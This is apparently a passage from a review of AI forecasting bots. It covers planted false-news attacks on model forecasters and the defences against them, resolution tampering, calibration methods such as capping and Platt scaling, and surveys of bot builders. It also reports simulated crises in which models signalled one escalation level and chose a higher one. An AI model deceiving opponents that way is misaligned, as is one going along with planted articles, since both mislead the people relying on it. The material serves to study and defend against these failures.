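Zhang and Stadie gave models two false articles about the same company, one favourable and one unfavourable. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% without the articles to 31% with both, although a cautious forecaster might be expected to stay near its original view, or near zero, when two reports conflict.

The model GLM-5.3 Flash initially predicted that Texas Instruments stock would rise 0.6% over five days. When the researchers gave it a false report of a large contract followed by a false report of a lawsuit, it predicted a 4% rise. When they swapped the order, it predicted a 6.5% fall. Across all the questions, the order of the articles mattered less than their content, but the article placed first had an advantage of about 9 percentage points.

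The models' reasons mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 reasons that Zhang and Stadie examined hedged about the direction. The format may have contributed, because the prompt asked for a single number and told the model never to refuse to give one. The model therefore could not indicate that a large rise and a large fall had both become more likely. A range, like those used for epidemic forecasts, would have let it do so.

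### Damage that average accuracy hides

After the attack, the forecasts got the direction right on 52% of the share-price questions, up from 48% before it. This difference is within the range of chance, and it is the net result of two large changes that cancel out.

| False article's direction | Questions | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
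| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |

The researchers had chosen each article's direction before they knew the outcome, so the articles were right about half the time. The forecasts mostly followed the articles, so they were also right about half the time, and someone who looked only at average accuracy would not notice the attack.

A real attacker would probably not choose directions this evenly. A trader who wanted to sell an overpriced bet would push up the probability of something unlikely, and most of the resulting errors would be in the same direction. The average would then get worse, as it did when Lu and Zhang's articles argued for Yes.

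Misleading articles had less effect on forecasts covering longer periods. On ForecastBench's share-price questions, a single false article reversed 72% of the forecasts it contradicted when they covered the next seven days, but 54% when they covered the next thirty. In Lu and Zhang's test, articles arguing for Yes also moved fewer forecasts on Metaculus questions (58%) than on Polymarket questions (74%). The Metaculus questions ran longer and had more detailed resolution criteria, but there were only 57 of them.

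### The cost of keeping false news out

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences on the newer models. In one, the forecasting model removes any passage it classifies as fabricated. In the test on share prices, this cut reversals from 74% to 23%, close to the chance rate. The other divides the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and takes the median, so that one false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts. This cut reversals from 82% to 14%.

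Filtering gave no measurable protection against articles that were mostly true. It removed only 35% of them, and they reversed 32% of the forecasts they contradicted with or without filtering. Dividing the archive worked except when several false articles ended up in different parts, which raised reversals to 38%.

Together the two defences worked against four false articles of either kind, with reversal rates of 11% and 7%, compared with 9% in a rerun without any attack. With sixteen mostly true articles, the rate rose to 18%. Zhang and Stadie count that as a failure of the defences under a rule they set beforehand, but with only 42 questions, 18% is not clearly different from the 9% that occurs by chance.

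With this protection, each forecast took 48 calls to a model instead of one, and the filter removed 39% of the genuine passages. Even without an attack, the combination changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a simple rerun. Accuracy did not measurably fall. In a separate test, the filter removed 47% of genuine articles that reported fresh news. On a subject with only one genuine report, a filter like that would often leave the forecaster with nothing. Only someone who controls the archive can use the combination, because a system that searches the open web can't divide the web into parts.

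### Hidden and feigned intentions

Checking whether articles are genuine doesn't help when they accurately report what a government wants people to believe. Suppose, using invented figures, that military build-ups of a certain size end in strikes 40% of the time, and newspapers then report progress in talks. If such reports are a quarter as likely before strikes as before a settlement, the forecast should fall to about 14%. But if a government that plans to attack would keep negotiating anyway, the reports might be 90% as likely, and the forecast should fall only to about 38%. The right forecast therefore depends on how often governments negotiate without meaning it, a base rate that few news articles give.

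Simulations give some evidence on how well models predict opponents who may not act as they signal. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini play against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, every model predicted its opponent's action, and it could signal one level of escalation but choose another. In one turn, a model signaled 175 and chose 850, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

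In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression, by 43 points on average. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were generally accurate but could be badly wrong when it mattered most. But their opponents were other language models, and governments may deceive differently and for different reasons.

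### The strikes on Iran in February 2026

Forecasters faced a real-world test on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran during talks between Washington and Tehran. The Jerusalem Post cites a Reuters report in which an Israeli defence official said that planners had set the date weeks earlier. The talks could still have been sincere, because a government can call off a planned attack if it gets what it wants, but outsiders could not see how far the preparations had gone.

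Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave several models only news published before the attack. The models mostly rated the risk of strikes as serious because of the size of the American deployment. They disagreed about whether the United States might prefer sanctions or diplomacy to strikes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave this a higher probability, citing reports of progress in the talks, and treated the build-up mainly as pressure on Iran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a much lower probability, on the grounds that backing down after the deployment would be too damaging.

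Li and colleagues describe the first response as susceptibility to a diplomatic smokescreen, but one outcome can't establish that. If Iran had made a large concession the next day, Claude's answer would have looked too rigid and the other two well judged. They wrote the questions and ran the models after the war had begun, and one question for the day before the attack refers to the announcement of the American operation by name. The models could not remember the outcome because their training data ended before the war, but these are still backtests rather than dated forecasts.

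Over the first week of the war, the models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political questions involving several actors. This fits with models having difficulty judging feigned or ambiguous intentions, though political questions may also be harder for people.

Some dated AI answers exist from before the attack. On 25 February, three days earlier, the Jerusalem Post pressed four chatbots to name the day of a hypothetical American strike on Iran. OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has the same date, which confirms that the test came before the attack.

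| Chatbot | Answer |
|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February |
| ChatGPT | 1 March, later changed to 3 March |
| Gemini | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March |
| Claude | Refused at first, then 7 or 8 March |

Grok's answer spread quickly online as a successful prediction. If the attack was equally likely on any of 14 days and four chatbots each picked one day at random, at least one would be right about 26% of the time. None of the chatbots had to judge whether the talks were sincere, because the question told them to assume a strike. They gave dates under pressure instead of probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The Jerusalem Post did not compare their answers with any human or market forecast for the same day.

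To show that a forecaster is vulnerable to deception, a case needs a dated probability, good evidence that someone was deceiving, and a human or market forecast from the same moment. Few public records have all three, and the Iran case doesn't. The human or market forecast matters because a low probability before a surprise is not by itself an error. If 5% of weeks that look alike from the outside end in an attack, 5% is the right forecast for all of them, including those that do. There would be more reason to suspect a forecaster that gave 5% when informed people gave 40%, or one that gave 5% for each of twenty such weeks when six ended in an attack.

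The same caution applies to the escalations that GPT-4o missed in Nemkova's study, where nothing suggests that anyone had deceived the model.

### Tampering with the answer

Most questions depend on a named source, such as an official statistic or a web page. Someone who alters that source, or gets it to publish an error, can make a question resolve Yes although the event never happened. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, and there is a 2% chance that someone will falsely make the source show it when it hasn't happened, the right forecast for the question is

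$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02 \approx 3\%$$

A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the event would still say 1%. That answer is more useful to most users, who want to know what will happen in the world, but it is the wrong price for a trader.

Planted news can have this effect too. Credible reports were enough to settle the question about Kevin McCarthy's resignation, so a convincing false report could in principle have fooled both the forecaster and the person who settled the question. The forecast would then have received an excellent score.

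The planted-news experiments can't show how AI forecasters handle this risk, because Lu and Zhang, like Zhang and Stadie, changed only the news that the models read and scored the forecasts against outcomes that the platforms or markets had already published. The people who run a live benchmark have to guard against tampering themselves. *FutureX* uses software to collect outcomes from 195 websites, so an altered page could settle a question wrongly unless someone noticed.

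## Surveys of bot builders and tests of remedies

After each FutureEval season, Metaculus surveys the bot builders about their methods and compares their answers with the bots' scores. Some practices that went with high scores, such as calculating base rates or limiting extreme probabilities, look like remedies for the failures described in earlier sections. Finding out whether a remedy works requires scoring a system with and without it on the same questions, which few people have done.

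### Winners' habits in autumn 2025

Metaculus received survey answers from 39 bot builders after the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prize money. Thirty-four of the 39 used a leading model, so the software around the model could explain more of the difference between bots than in earlier seasons.

In a review of its own analyses from May 2026, Metaculus singled out two habits that went with higher scores among the winners. They were calculating base rates "in a rigorous way" and capping, which means limiting every forecast to a range such as 5% to 95%. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the review.

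| Habit | Top 15 winners | Other 14 winners | Correlation with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates base rates | 6 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.032 |
| Caps probabilities | 7 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.005 |

These correlations come from small samples. If calculating base rates made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to one would still occur about 8% of the time.

Ten of the 29 winners looked up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the 10 non-winners did (p = 0.04). Among the winners, this habit had no clear link with score. Winners used 1.75 research sources on average, and non-winners used one. Across all 39 builders, the correlation between the number of sources and the total score was 0.42.

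### The same habits in spring 2026

Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026) repeats the exercise for the spring season. It correlates 33 features with the average scores of up to 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions.

| Habit | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | p-value, spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 | 0.91 |
| Caps probabilities | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 | 0.85 |
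| Uses more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 | 0.23 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | 34% of winners, 0% of others | +0.34 | 0.03 |

The links with base rates and capping disappeared. The other two kept the same direction, but none of the 33 features was statistically significant once Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Four features had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two if none of the 33 had an effect. The correction multiplies each p-value by 33 and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest, so the fourth smallest, 0.039, becomes 0.039 × 33/4 ≈ 0.32. Anyone who reported all four as discoveries should expect about one of them to be false.

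The spring result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from base rates either. With 41 bots, the measured correlation of 0.02 has a 95% interval from about −0.29 to 0.33. The two surveys also compared different groups, because the autumn figures for base rates and capping cover only winners.

After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus recommended combining several forecasts and manually reviewing the bot's past reasoning, based on that season's survey of bot builders. In spring 2026, these practices had correlations with score of −0.19 and 0.00, respectively. The strongest correlation was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast (0.42), but it wasn't significant after correction.

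### Why these correlations don't show cause

Suppose 20 bots come from full-time teams and average 10 points, while 20 come from hobbyists and average 0. If 15 of the teams' bots calculate base rates but only 5 of the hobbyists' bots do, the bots that calculate base rates average 7.5 points and the others average 2.5. The gap is 5 points, even though the calculation has no effect in this invented example.

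The survey is also skewed toward winners, because Metaculus required them to answer before it paid them. In the spring, 62% of respondents had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participating owners. Builders with weak bots who skip a useful practice will usually win nothing and drop out of the sample. Those who skip it and still win must have bots that are good for some other reason, which makes the practice look less useful than it is.

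Builders also describe their own work, and what one considers a rigorous base rate another may consider a guess. A habit that helps when done well but is easy to do badly could show no correlation with performance.

### When a cap helps and when it hurts

The scoring rule provides a better argument for capping than the surveys do. Suppose an event has a true chance of 97% and a bot answers 99.9%. Compared with answering 97%, the expected cost on the logarithmic score is

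$$0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.999} + 0.03 \ln\frac{0.03}{0.001} \approx -0.029 + 0.102 = 0.073$$

This is about 7 points per question on FutureEval's scale, while the bot team's entire deficit in spring 2026 was 1.25. Capping the forecast at 95% reduces the loss to 0.005, although 95% is also wrong.

| True chance | Answer | Expected cost, log score | Expected cost, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.9% | 0.073 | 0.0008 |
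| 97% | 95% (capped) | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1% (capped) | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 5% (capped) | 0.046 | 0.0024 |

If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and the bot knows it, a floor of 5% makes the forecast fifty times too high. For a bot that would otherwise answer 0.1%, the floor improves the logarithmic score only if more than about 1.3% of those events happen. A bot that sometimes misreads the question or relies on old news could easily be wrong that often, and Metaculus suggests this is why capping helped in autumn. Newer models may make fewer such errors, which would explain why the link vanished in spring, but nobody has checked.

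A capped forecast can be useless for planning even when it protects a tournament score. Suppose a bank asks for forecasts on 50 companies, each with a 0.1% chance of failing this year. With a 5% floor on each forecast, the expected number of failures is 2.5 instead of 0.05.

Capping forecasts also does little against planted news. Lu and Zhang's false articles raised the Tether forecast to 95%, and a 95% cap would not have lowered it.

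### Platt scaling with one curve

A cap changes only the extremes, while Platt scaling adjusts every forecast. If p is the original probability, the corrected one is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a L + b)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a and multiplying them by e^b. Forecasts move away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards 50% if a is below 1. A negative b lowers every forecast. The builder chooses the a and b that would have given the best logarithmic score on past questions.

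Take the invented forecaster from the first section, whose 90% forecasts came true 72% of the time and whose 70% forecasts came true 52% of the time. The curve through those two points has a = 0.64 and b = −0.46. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9, so the correction gives

$$9^{0.64} \times e^{-0.46} \approx 4.08 \times 0.63 = 2.57$$

which is a probability of 72%. But that forecaster was already right at 10% and 30%, and the same curve changes those forecasts to 13% and 27%. A real fit would use all the data and leave a smaller error in each place.

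When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both gains were statistically significant. The gain of 0.016 is worthwhile, since it equals the gain from correcting forecasts that are all too high, or all too low, by about 13 percentage points. However, the average doesn't show which questions improved.

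Some builders use a cruder version of Platt scaling called extremizing, in which they pick a value of a above 1 by hand. In the spring survey, extremizing had a correlation of −0.30 with score (p = 0.055 before correction). This is compatible with the gain from Platt scaling, because extremizing makes overconfidence worse. With a = 1.5, the overconfident forecaster's 90% would become 96%, when 72% is right. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* (2026), a collection of 37 builders' comments, one builder says their bot fell from 20th place to about 63rd after they added extremizing and several other features without testing them. Two others tried extremizing and removed it, while a fourth reports that calibrating the model's answer afterwards was valuable.

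### Different base rates in different sources

Applying one correction curve to all questions can make accurate forecasts worse when a forecaster is overconfident on only some kinds of question. Suppose that on political questions its 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time and its 10% forecasts 25% of the time. A curve with a = 0.5 and b = 0 corrects both exactly. Suppose the forecaster also correctly gives a 1% chance to each question about whether protests will increase tenfold. The same curve raises those forecasts to 9%.

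Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, addresses this with what he calls hierarchical Platt scaling. It keeps one shared curve but adds an offset for each source of questions:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a L + b + \delta_s)}}$$

where δ_s is the offset for source s. In the example, an offset of −2.3 for the protest questions would bring their forecasts back to 1% and leave the political ones alone. The fitting procedure penalizes large offsets, so a source with few past questions stays close to the shared curve.

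ForecastBench shows why this might matter. Murphy calculated how often each type of database question had resolved Yes:

| Source and question | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|
| ACLED: violence or protests increase tenfold | 0% |
| ACLED: any increase | 23% |
| US economic series | 42% |
| Share prices | 58% |
| Wikipedia: a vaccine question | 0% |
| Wikipedia: a chess player's rating rises by at least 1% | 1% |
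| Wikipedia: a swimming world record | 99% |

The table also shows that base rates differ within a source as well as between sources, which limits the method. With a = 0.5, the offset of −2.3 that keeps a 1% forecast at 1% would turn a 99% forecast into 50%. Each type of question, such as the vaccine questions or the swimming records, would therefore need its own offset.

### What each part of Murphy's system contributed

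Murphy tested the correction as part of a complete system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). Its agent searches for up to ten steps. At each step it writes down what Murphy calls a belief state, which consists of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system runs five separate times on each question and averages the five forecasts on the scale of L, the logarithm of the odds. Murphy backtested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half from markets and half from databases. Scores are on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50.

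The first comparison isolates the effect of the correction. It runs Gemini 3.1 Pro either alone without search or inside the full system, with or without market prices and base rates in the prompt.

| Forecaster | No correction | One curve | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.9 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| Model alone, with prices and base rates | 65.2 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| Full system | 69.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
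| Full system, with prices and base rates | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The hierarchical correction clearly helped the model working alone, mostly on database questions. It made no significant difference in the full system, presumably because an agent that can look up the figures has less need for a source-specific correction. Murphy says that a single curve hurts the model working alone, but the measured effect was only 0.2 points, an increase in one case and a decrease in the other.

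These gains may also be slightly overstated. Murphy fitted the correction for each question on all the other questions from the same two rounds. In live use, most of those questions would not have resolved yet, so the builder would have to assume that each source's errors stay the same from one season to the next.

The second comparison sets the full system against a plain search agent that has the same correction but keeps no belief state.

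| Model | Plain agent | Full system | Plain agent, with prices | Full system, with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 65.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 71.3 |

Kimi K2.5 gained about 6 points, while GPT-5.4 gained nothing. Kimi had also gained the most from the correction. Without the correction, the plain Kimi agent scored about 52 on market questions when the prompt had no prices, hardly better than always answering 50%. A remedy that helps one model a lot may therefore do nothing for another.

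Averaging the forecasts from several runs improved Murphy's results slightly. In a version without market prices or special data tools, a single run scored 66.6, the average of three runs scored 67.6 and the average of five scored 67.8. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities made no significant difference. A supervising model like the AIA Forecaster's did worse than a simple average.

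Murphy calls the market price the most powerful single input for market questions. Murphy added prices to the prompt for market questions and base rates to the prompt for database questions. The prices raised the full system's score on market questions from 77.1 to 84.8, while the base rates had a negligible effect on its score on database questions. Submitting the base rate for every database question, without using a model, scored 58.3, compared with 62.7 for the system.

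Murphy also limited every submitted forecast to between 5% and 95%. The tenfold-increase questions almost never resolve Yes, so the agent's forecasts on them were forced too high. This error has little effect on the Brier score, because answering 5% instead of 0% adds only 0.0025 when a question resolves No.

In one transcript, an agent found the base rate and then abandoned it. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After its first search, the agent noted that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time, and forecast 5%. It then read that President Trump had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its forecast to 65%. It stayed there for seven steps until it discovered that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update, and submitted 28%. The five runs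 averaged 57%, and the question resolved No. The order was real evidence, so moving away from 5% was reasonable. But the belief state had no fixed place for the base rate, and nothing stopped dramatic news from replacing it.

One builder in the spring collection describes software that picks a reference class and fixes a base rate before the model sees any news. The model may then move the forecast only a limited distance from that rate. The builder calls this the "single biggest lever" in their bot but gives no scores with and without it. The limit would also hold the forecast back when the news is decisive.

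### Better prompts and the "Bayesian" ones

Asking the model to reason better takes less work than building software, but the results are poor. Wilson reported in 2025 on an automated method for improving forecasting prompts. It helped GPT-4.1-nano significantly and GPT-4.1 moderately, but did not help DeepSeek-R1. Metaculus then used the revised GPT-4.1 prompt in the live autumn 2025 tournament, where it averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, compared with 4.71 for the original prompt. The revised prompt had done better when Metaculus scored it against the human crowd's forecasts, so agreeing with the crowd may have been the wrong target.

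Prompts with the word "Bayesian" in their descriptive title did significantly worse in both rounds of these experiments, though Metaculus notes that the samples were small. Murphy cites a 2025 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Most of the prompts made almost no difference, and explicitly telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made some forecasts worse.

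This counts against the idea that telling a model about Bayes' rule will cure base-rate neglect. A plausible explanation is that the rule requires the model to estimate likelihood ratios and judge which reports are independent. If it does this badly, its errors multiply, whereas a rougher judgement might have kept them small. Despite the "Bayesian" in BLF's name, Murphy says that the model's updates are not Bayesian inference in any technical sense.

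### More sources, similar questions and mixed models

Of the remedies, looking up similar questions has the most consistent support in surveys, though the two surveys asked about slightly different things. Resolved questions provide a reference class, while an open market gives a current price, and Murphy's result suggests that the price is more useful. Obscure subjects often have neither similar resolved questions nor an open market.

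Using several search services should help on obscure subjects, because one may find a page that another misses. Metaculus compared search services over three seasons in 2025 and found that none was consistently better, so the benefit, if it is real, comes from variety. But wider searching also finds more planted articles, as Zhang and Stadie showed. One builder had the bot refuse to forecast when its research was thin, and thinks the missed questions hurt its score. Any such loss reflects the tournament's rules more than the value of refusing, since a user might well prefer no answer to a bad one.

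Combining different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If n models have errors with standard deviation s and each pair of errors has correlation r, the error of their average has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}$$

If four models each have errors of 20 percentage points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error to 18.4 points, which is hardly an improvement. With a correlation of 0.4, the error falls to 14.8 points. Murphy found no gain from combining models that shared an architecture. Some builders add Grok because its errors differ from those of other models. But bots that combined more than one model did no better in the spring survey (−0.10), and different models given the same false article will tend to make the same error.

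### Open questions that look settled

Several builders report that their bots mistook open questions for ones already decided and gave near-certain answers. Tournament questions often ask whether something will happen "before 1 June", and only events after the question opens count. A bot that finds an earlier event of the same kind may conclude the answer is already Yes. One builder lost 90 points by not telling the system to assume the event had not happened yet. If that loss came from a single question, the bot assigned the actual outcome about 40% as much probability as its rivals did. Another builder attributes their worst result of the season, almost twice as bad as the next worst, to the same omission.

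The remedy is a sentence in the prompt or a check in the software. It takes almost no effort to add and targets a specific mistake, so it is a sensible precaution even without a controlled test.

### Which failures the remedies address

Researchers have tested hardly any remedy on the specific problem it is meant to fix, apart from the defences against planted news in the previous section. The base-rate remedies come closest to such a test, because ForecastBench's database questions depend heavily on base rates.

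| Remedy | Condition it could help with | Evidence for that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating base rates | Base rates | Negligible effect on Murphy's full system on database questions; otherwise average scores only |
| Hierarchical Platt scaling | Base rates | Helped a model alone on database questions, not the full system |
| Platt scaling with one curve | Base rates, if the bot leans towards Yes | Average scores only |
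| "Bayesian" prompts | Base rates | Average scores only, which got worse |
| Similar questions and markets | Base rates; obscure subjects that have a market | Prices helped on market questions; past questions have only survey averages |
| Several research sources | Obscure subjects | Average scores only |
| Guard against treating open questions as settled | Misleading news, though nobody intends to deceive | Builders' accounts only |
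| Less weight on politicians' statements than on their actions | Deception | One builder's impression |
| Capping | Confident errors of any kind | Average scores only |
| Combining different models | Errors that the models don't share | Average scores only |
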